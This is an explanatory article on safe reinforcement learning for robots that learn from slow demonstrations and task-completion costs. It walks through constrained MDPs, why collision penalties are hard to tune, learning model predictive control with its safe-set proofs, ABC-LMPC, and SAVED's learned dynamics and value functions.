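# Safe reinforcement learning from imperfect demonstrations and task-completion rewards

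## The learning problem: a success signal, constraints and imperfect demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, often a robot, learns to make sequences of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical signal of how well they worked. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do. These limits matter a great deal when training a physical robot, because an arm that has to hit a table a few hundred times to learn to avoid it may break first.

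In one common version of the problem, the designer can recognise a finished task, such as a tied knot or a cable in its slot, and can list states that the robot must never enter, but has no formula for scoring everything in between. The designer may also have some recordings of a person or a crude controller doing the task slowly. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for this setting in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*. It lets a robot explore only while it has a plan for getting back to states from which it has already succeeded.

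### States, policies, values and plans

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state (for a robot arm, the angles and speeds of its joints) and chooses an action (torques on those joints). The world then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward or incurs a cost. Control engineers tend to use costs and machine-learning researchers tend to use rewards, but a cost is a reward with the sign flipped. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

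A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. The value function of a policy gives the total reward, or total cost, that the agent can expect from a given state onward if it keeps following that policy. Santana (2025) gives an example in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, in which three routes lead on from a state, with total rewards of 5, 10 and −5. A policy that takes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gives the state a value of 0.5, while one with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 gives it a value of 7.5. A state's value therefore depends on the policy and changes as the agent improves. Values also satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus the expected value of the state that follows. If the designer wants the near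 future to count for more, the second term is multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. An algorithm can use this recursion to learn values from single steps without waiting for the end of the task.

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers can sometimes derive one from physics; otherwise the agent has to estimate it from data. The agent can then use the model for model predictive control (MPC). It simulates many candidate sequences of, for example, 15 actions, picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome, executes only the first action, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Replanning after every action keeps small errors in the model from accumulating. However, the agent doesn't account for what happens beyond the end of the simulated sequences. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a racing car whose planner looks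 only a short way ahead and so ignores the curve just beyond.

### A cost that marks only completion

Designers often write a dense cost, which changes at every step and guides the agent toward the goal. Distance to the goal is an obvious choice, but it fails when a large obstacle is in the way, because every detour at first increases the distance and the agent stays pressed against the obstacle. Hand-written guidance can also limit performance. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a racing agent that never found the fastest line through a bend because it was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track.

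The task-completion cost avoids all such guidance. Write G for the goal set, the states that count as finished. Then the cost of a state x is

C(x) = 1 if x is outside G, and C(x) = 0 if x is in G.

One attempt at the task is called an iteration, or episode, and its total cost is the iteration cost. With a limit of 100 steps, the iteration cost is 30 for an agent that reaches the goal after 30 steps and stays there, and 100 for one that never arrives. Minimising this cost therefore means reaching the goal as soon as possible and staying there. Control theorists call this the shortest-time problem, except that here the agent does not know the dynamics at the outset. With this cost, the value function is the expected number of steps still to go.

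Much larger systems use the same signal. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Such a model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their reward is −1 for each step, 0 at the end of a successful episode and a large negative constant at the end of a failed one.

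This cost is convenient for the designer but hard to learn from. Every attempt that misses the goal costs exactly 100, whether the gripper stopped a centimetre short or spent the whole time in a corner. Learning works by comparing costs, so the robot can't tell which of these failures was better. If random actions reach the goal in one attempt out of 10,000, then at 100 steps per attempt and ten steps per second, the robot would take about 28 hours on average to succeed once. MPC has the same problem. If the goal is 60 steps away and the planner looks 15 steps ahead, every plan it considers costs 15.

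How hard it is to learn from a sparse reward depends on how often the agent reaches the goal by chance. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a constant reward of −1 per step works well if the untrained, random policy reaches the goal often enough, with a working threshold of about ten times in 20,000 steps. Above that threshold, four kinds of real robot learned from scratch using camera images, with roughly one to four and a half hours of experience each. In simulation, the agents learned more slowly than agents with a distance-based reward, but eventually reached the target about three times as fast on an easy reaching task and twice as fast on a harder one. This is decent evidence that the reward signal is sound and that the difficulty lies in exploration. It does not help much with safety, because the robots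 only had to approach a target and the formulation had no forbidden states, so they could start by moving randomly, which a surgical robot cannot do.

### Constraints as a separate requirement

The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In addition to the reward, the process has one or more constraint costs, each with a limit. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep each expected total cost within its limit.

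For robots, the constraint cost is usually binary, with c(x) = 1 if the user has forbidden state x, for instance because it involves a collision, and c(x) = 0 otherwise. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses this form because yes-or-no labels are easier to provide than a graded scale of danger. It also ends the episode at the first violation, so the cost can equal 1 at most once per episode, and its expected undiscounted total is the probability of a violation during the episode. A limit of 0.05 therefore allows a violation in one attempt out of twenty on average.

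A requirement of this probabilistic kind is a chance constraint. Engineers can also require that no violation ever occur, as they often do for torque limits or minimum distances between vehicles. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such hard constraints are much more difficult for a learning agent, and that in practice an external filter tends to enforce them. An agent that is still estimating how its own body moves can usually aim only to bound the probability of a violation, so "safe" in this literature rarely means that violations never occur.

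### Why not just penalise collisions?

It would be simpler to keep a single cost and add a large penalty for each collision. The trouble is choosing the number.

Take a task with a horizon of 100 steps, so that standing still costs 100. At its present level of skill the agent can attempt the task and reach the goal in 30 steps with probability 0.6. Otherwise it collides after 20 steps, which ends the episode and adds a penalty P. The expected cost of an attempt is

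0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (20 + P) = 26 + 0.4P.

With P = 0, a collision gives a return of −20, far better than waiting. It is even better than success, because the crash stops the per-step penalty ten steps earlier. P has to exceed 10 before success is better than a collision, and 80 before a guaranteed collision is worse than doing nothing. Once P passes 185, the average return from an attempt falls below −100 and the agent does best to stand still. It then gathers no experience and does not improve.

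A designer might pick 150 and move on, but the upper bound shifts with the agent's skill. If an attempt ends in a collision with probability q, and the two durations stay the same, trying and standing still break even at

P = 10 + 70/q.

For q = 0.4 this gives the 185 from before, for q = 0.1 it gives 710, and for q = 0.01 it gives 7,010. Suppose the user will accept one collision in a hundred attempts and would rather have the robot stay put than run a higher risk. The penalty should then be about 7,000. Under that penalty, the beginner, who still collides in 40% of attempts, has an expected cost of 2,830 for trying and 100 for not trying. With a penalty of 150, trying is worthwhile as long as fewer than half of all attempts end in a collision.

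Designers get this wrong in practice. Knox and colleagues took nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and compared a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. They then used the same break-even calculation as above to find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally under each function. Even under the strictest, that rate was 2,000 times a rough estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine came from a racing video game, for which this comparison is hardly fair. Knox and colleagues accept that a heavier crash penalty can leave the car parked forever, and suggest starting from a reasonably good policy or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

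Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, raise a more general objection to penalties across deep learning. A penalty coefficient sets an exchange rate between performance and violations, whereas the user wants to set the level of violations. Finding the coefficient that produces the desired level takes repeated training runs, and on a robot each run causes more collisions. Sometimes no such coefficient exists. Their example is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at most ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is the point where sin(x) = ε. If one minimises cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead, every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which is needlessly strict. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no value of c gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues do not object to penalties for mere preferences,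 and they grant that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

A compromise is to let the algorithm adjust the penalty's weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. The weight rises while measured constraint violations exceed their limit and falls while they are below it. Because the weight rises only in response to violations, an agent that starts with a low weight and no other information will have some collisions before the weight is high enough to deter them. The methods in the SAVED family use a model to predict violations and reject plans that would lead to them before the robot moves.

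### Two meanings of "safe"

The binary indicator counts a state as safe if it satisfies the constraints at that moment, regardless of what happens next. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall ten metres away therefore counts as safe, because it has not hit anything yet.

The second sense concerns what the agent can still do from its current state. In SAVED and its successors, the safe set contains the states from which the agent or a demonstrator has already completed the task. After each successful attempt, the algorithm adds every state visited along the way. Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), whose method *LS³* applies the idea to camera images, explain that from such a state the agent can avoid a violation by finishing the task as before.

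The safe set is much smaller than the set of allowed states. A harmless empty corner of the workspace is outside it if no successful attempt ever passed through that corner. The speeding car is also outside, unless an earlier run passed the wall at that speed and reached the goal. In a random environment, membership is evidence that the agent will succeed from a state but not a guarantee, because an agent that succeeded once may fail the next time, particularly if its policy has changed.

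Recovery RL uses a broader criterion. It accepts any state-action pair whose estimated discounted probability of a future violation is below a threshold, even if no one has ever finished the task from there. "Low-risk" is a clearer name for those states, since an agent in the harmless corner would be at low risk but have no known way to the goal.

### What a slow demonstration contributes

A suboptimal demonstration completes the task and respects the constraints, but wastes time. It might come from a person steering the robot remotely with an unsteady hand, or from a simple feedback controller that an engineer tuned in an afternoon. (Demonstrations that fail or break constraints are a different matter and have uses of their own.)

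A demonstration that takes 60 steps when 30 would do is still very useful to an agent with a task-completion cost. It gives the agent an attempt that costs less than 100, which random exploration might have taken days to find. It also shows how many steps remain from each state along its path, such as 40 at step 20 and 10 at step 50. A value function trained on those numbers predicts lower costs for states further along the path, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can distinguish promising plans from useless ones. The 60 recorded moves are data for the dynamics model, and the states along the path make up the first safe set.

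The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to make the demonstrator's action in each recorded state as probable as possible. It minimises the sum of −log π(u | x) over the recorded state-action pairs, where π(u | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to action u in state x. This sum does not include the task cost, so a perfect clone of a 60-step demonstration also takes 60 steps. To take the 30-step route, the policy would have to choose actions that the demonstrator did not choose, which the training objective penalises. Amin and colleagues likewise regard the quality of the demonstrations as a limit on how well imitation can perform.

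Real clones often fall short of that ceiling. A small mistake takes the robot slightly off the recorded path, where the policy has less data to guide it and makes a larger mistake. If each step carried a 1% chance of permanently leaving the path, only about 37% of 100-step attempts would stay on it. This is why *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in execution, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets. The same survey reports that cloning from human demonstrations has solved tasks on which the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison failed. So cloning is a respectable baseline, and it may be enough when the demonstrations are good and plentiful. But to get from 60 steps to 30, the agent must be able to judge actions that nobody demonstrated, which requires using the task's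 cost with either a model or trial and error.

### Repeated tasks, similar starts, one goal

SAVED and LS³ make the same assumptions about the task. The robot performs it repeatedly, as in assembly or suturing, starting each attempt from nearly the same state and with a fixed goal set. The user supplies successful demonstrations and an indicator of whether the current state violates a constraint. Recovery RL doesn't need task demonstrations, but it requires recorded examples of constraint violations. LS³ also needs some of these examples.

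A record of past successes helps only if the next attempt passes near the recorded states, which is likely when the starts are close together. If the goal moves, the value function's estimates of the steps remaining all become wrong, and states in the safe set may no longer lead to the goal. Thananjeyan and colleagues left wide ranges of starts and goals to future work on SAVED. The problem as they posed it therefore includes a robot that ties the same suture repeatedly, but not one that clears a different table each time.

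## Why planning back to previously successful states works

Under a task-completion cost, a short-horizon planner cannot rank its plans when the goal is beyond its horizon. It may also choose a plan that ends at high speed just in front of a wall. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) solves both problems by requiring every plan to end in a state from which an earlier attempt completed the task. The method, learning model predictive control (LMPC), assumes known dynamics, which allowed Rosolia and Borrelli to prove that the controller never runs out of valid plans and that no attempt has a higher cost than the one before. SAVED adapts LMPC to robots whose dynamics are unknown.

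### What the controller stores and what it solves

During each attempt, the controller records the states the system visits and the actions it takes. The states from successful attempts make up the safe set. Rosolia and Borrelli call it the sampled safe set because it is a sample from the much larger set of all states from which some sequence of actions leads to the goal without a violation. Computing the larger set is hard for nonlinear systems, but recording visited states takes only memory.

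For each stored state x, the controller records Q(x), the cost the attempt incurred from x onward. If several attempts passed through x, it keeps the lowest cost. Under a task-completion cost, Q(x) is therefore the number of steps from x to the goal on the shortest recorded route.

At every time step, the controller looks for the sequence of N actions that minimises

C(x(0)) + C(x(1)) + … + C(x(N−1)) + Q(x(N)),

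where x(0) is the current state and x(1) to x(N) are the states that the dynamics model predicts. No state or action in the plan may violate a constraint, and x(N) must lie in the safe set. As in any MPC, the controller executes only the first action and then plans again.

The plan is effectively N new steps followed by the rest of an old route. Suppose the only recorded attempt took 60 steps and the horizon N is 15. A plan that ends at a state with 45 recorded steps to go takes 60 steps in total. Another that cuts a corner and ends where 38 steps remain takes 53, so the planner can now distinguish the two. The planner excludes the plan that ends in front of the wall because its last state is not in the safe set.

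### Why a valid plan always exists

A controller like this could follow a good plan for one step and then have no plan left that meets the conditions. Rosolia and Borrelli rule this out by induction over the time steps.

At the start of an attempt, the controller can reuse the first N actions of any earlier successful attempt. Those actions form a valid plan because they began in the same state, violated no constraints, and led to a state that is now in the safe set.

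Now suppose the controller has a valid plan at some later step, with predicted states x(0) to x(N). The last of these is in the safe set, so the controller has a record of the action u that an earlier attempt took there and of the state s that followed, which is also in the safe set. The controller executes the first action of its plan. Since the model is exact and the world deterministic, the machine arrives precisely at x(1). From there, the controller can take the N−1 actions left over from the old plan and append u. This new sequence passes through x(2), …, x(N) and ends in s. It has N steps, violates nothing and ends in the safe set, so a valid plan exists at this step too, and by the same argument at every step after it. (If x(N) is already the goal, then u is the action that keeps the machine there.)

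The controller doesn't have to use this shifted plan, and usually finds a cheaper one. The shifted plan matters because it is always available.

### Why the cost never rises

The shifted plan also limits the cost. Compared with the original plan, it drops C(x(0)), which the machine has already incurred, and replaces Q(x(N)) with C(x(N)) + Q(s). This replacement does not increase the total, because Q(x(N)) is the cost of x(N) plus the recorded cost from s onward, and Q(s) is at most that recorded cost. The shifted plan therefore costs at most the old total minus C(x(0)), and the best plan at the new step costs no more than the shifted plan. Under a task-completion cost, this means the planned total falls by at least 1 with every step outside the goal.

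If the previous attempt took 60 steps, the first plan of the new attempt costs at most 60, because repeating the previous attempt is one of the options. After one step the planned total is at most 59, after two steps at most 58, and so on. The total is zero only in the goal and cannot be negative, so the machine arrives after 60 steps at the latest. In general,

cost of the previous attempt ≥ cost of the first plan ≥ cost of the new attempt.

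The 2016 proof doesn't strictly cover task-completion costs, because it assumes a continuous cost and these jump from 1 to 0 at the edge of the goal. *Minimum Time Learning Model Predictive Control* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) closes this gap by adding a deadline. If the fastest attempt so far took T steps, an N-step plan made at step t may end only in a stored state that is at most T − t − N steps from the goal. By step T − N, only the goal qualifies, so the machine reaches it by step T. The deadline also leaves the optimiser fewer stored states to search.

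### What the proofs assume

The argument needs all of the following:

- The controller knows the dynamics exactly, and they are deterministic. Otherwise the machine may miss x(1), and repeating u need not lead to s.
- Someone supplies one attempt that reaches the goal without a violation. It may be very slow. For a racing car, Rosolia and Borrelli suggest following a path at low speed.
- Every attempt starts from the same state. The 2019 version relaxes this a little and allows any start from which some N-step plan leads into the part of the safe set that meets the deadline.
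- The optimiser finds the best plan at every step. In fact it is enough if the plan is no more expensive than the shifted one, so a controller with a mediocre optimiser could keep the shifted plan in reserve and use it whenever the optimiser found nothing better.
- The cost, the constraints and the goal stay the same between attempts, the cost is zero in the goal and positive elsewhere, and the machine can remain in the goal once it is there.

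Of these, a physical robot is least likely to satisfy the first.

### An example in which nothing improves

The proofs guarantee only that the cost does not rise. It may stay the same, as a small grid can show.

A robot must get from cell (0,0) to cell (4,0). Each move takes it one cell horizontally or vertically and has a cost of 1. The robot may not wait before it reaches the goal, and cell (2,0) is forbidden. The demonstration goes up to row 3, across to column 4 and down to the goal in 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 moves. The safe set consists of the 11 cells on this path. Q is 10 at the start, 7 at the corner (0,3), 1 at (4,1) and 0 at the goal.

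With a horizon of 3, the robot can reach two stored cells from (0,0) in exactly three moves. One is (0,1), by overshooting and coming back, for a total of 3 + 9 = 12. The other is (0,3), for a total of 3 + 7 = 10. The planner chooses (0,3) because its total is lower, so the robot moves up to (0,1). From there, the best plan ends at (1,3), with a total of 3 + 6 = 9. Three routes lead to (1,3) in three moves, and if the planner breaks ties in favour of the demonstration, the robot moves up again. It does the same at (0,2), then follows the demonstration from (0,3) to the goal. The attempt takes 10 moves and adds no new cells to the safe set, so every later attempt is identical.

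With a horizon of 4, the first plan still has a total of 10, because the only four-move route to the goal runs through the forbidden cell. The robot moves up, to (0,1). From there it can plan along row 1 to (4,1), for a total of 4 + 1 = 5, while continuing with the demonstration would take 9 moves. It moves right to (1,1), which is four moves from the goal, and finishes in 6 moves. This is the fewest possible, since any route between the start and the goal has an even number of moves and the only four-move route is blocked.

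The extra move of foresight matters because the demonstration already takes a shortest route between any two of its cells that are at most three moves apart. The shortcuts all run from column 0 to column 4 and take at least four moves, so a planner with a horizon of 3 cannot plan a complete one. It could still take one by chance. If the tie at (0,1) had gone the other way, the robot would have moved right to (1,1), planned the three moves to (4,1) and finished in 6 moves. The theorem holds in both cases but cannot be used to predict which will occur.

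The same can happen in continuous motion. Rosolia, Lian and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality and Convergence Properties of the Iterative Learning Model Predictive Controller*, used LMPC to bring a moving point to rest at a target, with a limit on its acceleration and a cost that grew with distance, speed and effort. With a limit of 2, LMPC found the optimal trajectory using a horizon of 3. With a limit of 1.5, it settled on a suboptimal trajectory at that horizon but found the optimum with a horizon of 4. The reason is similar to that in the grid. With the acceleration at its limit, a short stretch of trajectory with fixed ends had seven active constraints on six variables, leaving the planner no room to vary it. For linear systems with quadratic costs, Rosolia and colleagues proved that if the active constraints on such stretches are linearly independent, every attempt is strictly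 better than the last until the trajectory is optimal. The user can check this condition once the controller has settled, and lengthen the horizon if the condition fails.

This result corrects a claim in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2017) that, for linear systems with convex costs and constraints, any trajectory the controller settles on is globally optimal if the horizon is longer than 1. The example with a horizon of 3 contradicts that claim, though the loss was small because the trajectory was the best possible from the third state onward.

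For nonlinear systems, the theory guarantees at most a local optimum, and only under further conditions, but the method can still do well in practice. In one of the 2016 simulations, a car had to drive 54 units around an elliptical obstacle and stop in as few steps as possible, changing its speed by at most 1 per step. The first trajectory, from a brute-force search, took 39 steps. The next five attempts took 21, 18, 17, 16 and 16. Rosolia and Borrelli then started a standard solver from the final trajectory, and it found nothing better nearby. The result is also close to the global optimum, because a car that starts and ends at rest under this limit covers at most 49 units in 14 steps, so any controller would need at least 15.

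### Hitting a stored state exactly

If a plan must end exactly on a stored point, the optimiser has to choose one point from a list that grows with every attempt and fit a trajectory to it. This makes the problem a mixed-integer programme, which is slow to solve even when the dynamics are linear.

For linear systems, Rosolia and Borrelli got around this in 2017 by replacing the stored points with their convex hull, which contains all weighted averages of the points, and interpolating Q between the points. In a linear system, if two states each reach the goal under their own sequence of actions, the average of the states reaches it under the average of the sequences. The guarantees still hold, and computing time falls by several orders of magnitude. The method requires convex constraints as well as linearity. In the grid, the convex hull of the demonstration is a full rectangle that includes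 the forbidden cell.

Hashimoto, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates*, still describe exact matching as hard to achieve in practice for nonlinear systems. They train a neural network on past trajectories and let plans end anywhere that its output is below a threshold, which turns the planning problem into an ordinary nonlinear programme. Their controller still requires known dynamics. SAVED and LS³ also replace the exact set with a learned approximation.

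### What noise does to the argument

Suppose a drone once passed a post with ten centimetres to spare and then reached its goal. All the states on its path are now in the safe set. If it returns to the same point and repeats the same action in a gust of wind, it may hit the post.

Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2019) explain in *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* that a recorded trajectory belongs to one sequence of disturbances, and that with different disturbances the same policy may take the machine from a stored state to one that is neither stored nor safe. The proof above then fails in two places, because the machine may not arrive at x(1) and the appended action u may not lead to s.

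Their remedy is to build the safe set from all the states that the disturbances could have produced, including those that never occurred. This requires bounded disturbances, and their construction applies only to linear systems. The plan also has to be a list of policies instead of actions, because a fixed list of actions cannot respond to a disturbance such as a gust. Each policy specifies what to do in whatever state the machine has reached by that step.

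### ABC-LMPC: noise and nonlinear dynamics together

*ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) extended the guarantees to systems that are both noisy and nonlinear. "ABC" stands for "adjustable boundary conditions", meaning the start and the goal can change during training. The next state is f(x, u, w), where w is a disturbance drawn independently at each step from a known distribution over a bounded set. The method still requires f to be known.

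The safe set now contains the goal and every state that any earlier controller could have reached under any possible sequence of disturbances. A plan is a sequence of policies that must satisfy the constraints and end in the safe set whatever disturbances occur. The planner replaces Q with the expected remaining cost from a given state under the earlier controller that did best from that state, and it minimises the expected total cost.

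The proof follows the same pattern as before. The shifted plan keeps the remaining policies and then switches to an earlier controller, chosen according to where the disturbances have left the machine. The safe set includes every state this controller might take the machine to next, so the machine stays inside it.

The proof makes three explicit assumptions. First, the cost must be zero in the goal and at least some fixed positive amount outside it, which a task-completion cost satisfies. Second, the controller must be able to hold the machine in the goal against every possible disturbance. Third, if training starts from a demonstrator's policy, that policy must respect the constraints under every possible disturbance and have a finite expected cost from every state it might reach. This requires much more than one successful demonstration, since a person who completes the task 99 times and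 crashes on the hundredth does not qualify. The proof also implicitly assumes that the controller can solve the planning problem exactly, which Thananjeyan and colleagues describe as typically intractable.

Under these assumptions, a valid plan always exists, the probability that the machine is still outside the goal tends to zero over time, and the expected cost from a given start does not rise from one iteration to the next. A single attempt can still take longer than the previous one, because the guarantee on cost applies only to the average. The expected costs converge, but as in the grid, not necessarily to the optimum.

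### Moving the start and the goal

To move the start, the controller picks a state in the safe set after each iteration and plans a short excursion from it. The excursion leaves the set toward the start the user wants and returns to the set under every possible disturbance. Near the end of the excursion, the machine is always within one planning horizon of the safe set, so the next iteration can begin from a state there even though no successful attempt has passed through it. The new attempt adds its states to the safe set, which lets the next excursion go further.

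This works only if the user supplies a measure of distance to the desired start and the robot can move from the goal back towards that start while the goal remains reachable. An arm moving through free space can usually do that, but a robot that cuts tissue cannot.

When the goal changes, the controller can usually reuse its old trajectories. It keeps those that enter the new goal, discards everything after entry and recalculates the costs. If the goal in the grid moved to (3,3), the states along the first six moves of the demonstration would form the new safe set, with Q falling from 6 to 0. If few trajectories cross the new goal, the controller has to build a safe set outward from the goal by the method of excursions.

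### How ABC-LMPC performed

The version that Thananjeyan and colleagues tested only approximates the one in the proofs. They used five attempts per iteration to represent all the states that the disturbances could produce. They counted a state as safe if it lay within a fixed distance of a stored one, and used neural networks to estimate the remaining cost. The planner sampled 400 fixed sequences of actions, kept the best 40, sampled again around those and repeated this for five rounds. It discouraged violations with large penalties, 10⁶ for a plan that ended outside the safe set and 10⁸ for breaking a constraint. So none of the guarantees strictly applies to the results, and the experiments are best read as testing whether the method works without them.

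The experiments used three simulated tasks, all with the task-completion cost. In the first, a point mass had to get around a large obstacle within 50 steps. The demonstrations had an average cost of 42.58, and after one iteration ABC-LMPC's cost was about 20. In the second, a flat arm with seven joints had to reach past an obstacle, and the cost fell from 37.77 to about 18. No collisions occurred in either task. These costs were about as low as SAVED's best in ten iterations, although SAVED had to learn the dynamics and ABC-LMPC was given them.

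Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the excursions on a point mass, using 100 demonstrations from a start 25 units from the goal. The controller had to work outward to two more distant starts, chosen because it could not complete the task from them even after 30 iterations with only the original demonstrations. With excursions, it was completing the task from both within 20 iterations, again without collisions. From (−60, −20), its cost was then 22.4, against 23 for the best run of SAVED, which had received 100 demonstrations from that start. From (−70, 0), its cost was 29.4 against 21, which is 40% slower, although Thananjeyan and colleagues call this competitive. The absence of collisions is encouraging, but 20 iterations of five attempts make only 100 attempts for each start, and 100 attempts without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

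The controller also immediately handled new goals introduced after two iterations, for both the point mass and the arm. These were fairly easy cases because the new goals were in regions it had already visited, and in the point-mass task Thananjeyan and colleagues had enlarged the goals so that more of the old trajectories would cross them.

The third task combined both techniques and used no demonstrations. The pendulum's first goal was to hang straight down, which it could do without acting. Over about ten iterations, the excursions moved its start progressively higher, and then the goal switched to the upright position. By iteration 18 the cost was zero, but the pendulum was then starting less than one degree from upright and only had to balance. At iteration 12, it had started 32 degrees from upright, inside the 45-degree zone that counted as the goal, and still spent 36 of its 40 steps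 outside the zone. The test for being in the goal considered only the angle, so a pendulum could fall through the zone and out again. The assumption that the controller can hold the machine in the goal therefore failed there.

*SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026) criticises the planner, arguing that a large constant penalty makes the controller too cautious and citing reports that this kind of sampling can return invalid plans when the system is noisy. Its own controller solves the planning problem for many penalty weights in parallel. Among the plans whose predicted paths satisfy the constraints, it uses the one with the lowest objective value. If no plan satisfies them, it uses the one with the smallest violation. It made more than 100 decisions per second on a small off-road vehicle.

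## How SAVED plans with a learned value function and two constraints

LMPC and ABC-LMPC both plan with known equations of motion, which are not available for a surgical robot pulling a thread through a loop. SAVED keeps the rule that every plan must end where an earlier attempt succeeded, but it learns the dynamics, the future cost and the safe set needed to apply it.

SAVED applies the user's tests for the goal and for constraint violations to states predicted by its model. A bump sensor isn't enough, because it detects only actual contact. A program must be able to compute from predicted joint angles whether the arm would be touching the table.

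### Five networks for the dynamics

The dynamics model comes from PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), an earlier algorithm that Chua, Calandra and colleagues designed to learn from little data and presented in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). On a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed an eighth as many samples as soft actor-critic and 1/125 as many as proximal policy optimisation, two standard algorithms that learn without a dynamics model.

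PETS trains five neural networks. Each takes the current state and an action and outputs a normal distribution for the change in state, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for every coordinate. If a coordinate actually changes by d, the training loss is

(d − μ)²/σ² + log σ².

The first term is large when the prediction misses by much more than σ. The second term grows with σ², so the network cannot keep the loss low by making σ² huge everywhere. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the network learns how random the outcome is in each situation without needing labels for it. For example, it might predict a larger variance for pushing a block across a rough table than for moving through empty air.

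This variance covers only randomness in the world, which more data cannot reduce. The differences between the five networks represent epistemic uncertainty. Each network trains on its own sample of the recorded transitions, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set. Each sample therefore omits about 37% of the transitions and repeats some of the others. The networks still make similar predictions where the data are dense, but their predictions tend to diverge where the data are sparse because they have few training examples in common there.

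Suppose the five networks predict that a push will move a block by 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 cm, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 cm. Randomness contributes a variance of 0.0025, and disagreement among the networks contributes 0.08, which is 32 times as much. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and a few more pushes of that kind would remove most of it.

A single network's variance can't serve this purpose, because the loss doesn't constrain it outside the training data. Chua and colleagues found that it sometimes fell to zero there and sometimes grew extremely large, so they kept it between the lowest and highest values seen in training. On their four simulated tasks, ensembles of probabilistic networks performed best on all but the simplest. A single network that output only a point prediction did worst.

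To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS simulates it 20 times. At each step of a simulated rollout, one of the five networks predicts a distribution, and the next state is drawn at random from it. In the variant that SAVED uses, each rollout keeps the same network to the end. Picking a network afresh at every step can make a dangerous sequence look safe. Suppose every network is wrong by 0.2 cm per step, some to the left and some to the right. After 15 steps, a rollout that keeps its network has drifted by 3 cm, while one that keeps switching has typically drifted by only about 0.8 cm, because the errors partly cancel. If there is a post 2 cm to the side, only the rollout that keeps its network is likely to hit it. The real dynamics do not change from step to step, so a persistent error is more realistic. Chua and colleagues found that the method of simulating rollouts made only a small difference,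 but they measured reward on tasks without forbidden states.

PETS is still in use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on it to reduce emissions, and *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares ways of training the five networks. In the opening phase of the emissions work, the agent seeks out the states where the predictions vary most, because it should learn the most there. SAVED's agent instead tends to avoid places it has little data about, because the predictions there vary widely. Some rollouts then collide or end in the wrong place, which leads the planner to reject the sequence.

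This caution depends on the networks disagreeing when they are wrong. All five train on the same attempts, so if the table has a wet patch that no attempt has crossed, they may all predict normal friction there.

### A value function that starts from the demonstrations

SAVED uses a second ensemble of five networks to estimate the value function V(x), the expected number of steps from state x to the goal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes two stages of training. In the first, the networks learn to predict the number of steps remaining in the demonstrations, using 30 passes over the data.

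Once the agent takes actions that nobody demonstrated, the old counts go out of date. SAVED then corrects the values by temporal differences, which compare the estimates for two successive states. Suppose V is 40 at state x, and the agent steps to a state x′ where V is 35. The step has a cost of 1, so the new target for x is 1 + 35 = 36. The temporal-difference error is the target minus the old estimate, which is −4, and training moves V(x) towards 36. The state before x had a value of 41, and its target now falls towards 37, so the effect of a shortcut spreads back along the path. The algorithm makes 15 passes over its data after each attempt.

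This kind of target needs only a single step, so the agent can also learn from attempts that never reached the goal. However, any error in V(x′) passes into V(x).

SAVED also handles old experience differently from LMPC, which keeps the lowest cost recorded from a state. SAVED fits a single value function to all transitions so far, which it stores in a replay buffer. If the buffer contains an old step from x with a target of 40 and a new one with a target of 36, the network will tend to predict about 38. The estimate can therefore be higher than the lowest cost the agent has achieved from that state. In ABC-LMPC, Thananjeyan and colleagues instead fitted a separate value function to the data from each iteration.

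The value function allows SAVED to plan over a short horizon. Thananjeyan reports that SAVED used a horizon of 15 steps in four simulated navigation tasks. The comparison version of PETS had no value function, so its plans had to reach the goal, which required 25 to 35 steps. Longer plans take longer to simulate and give prediction errors more time to build up.

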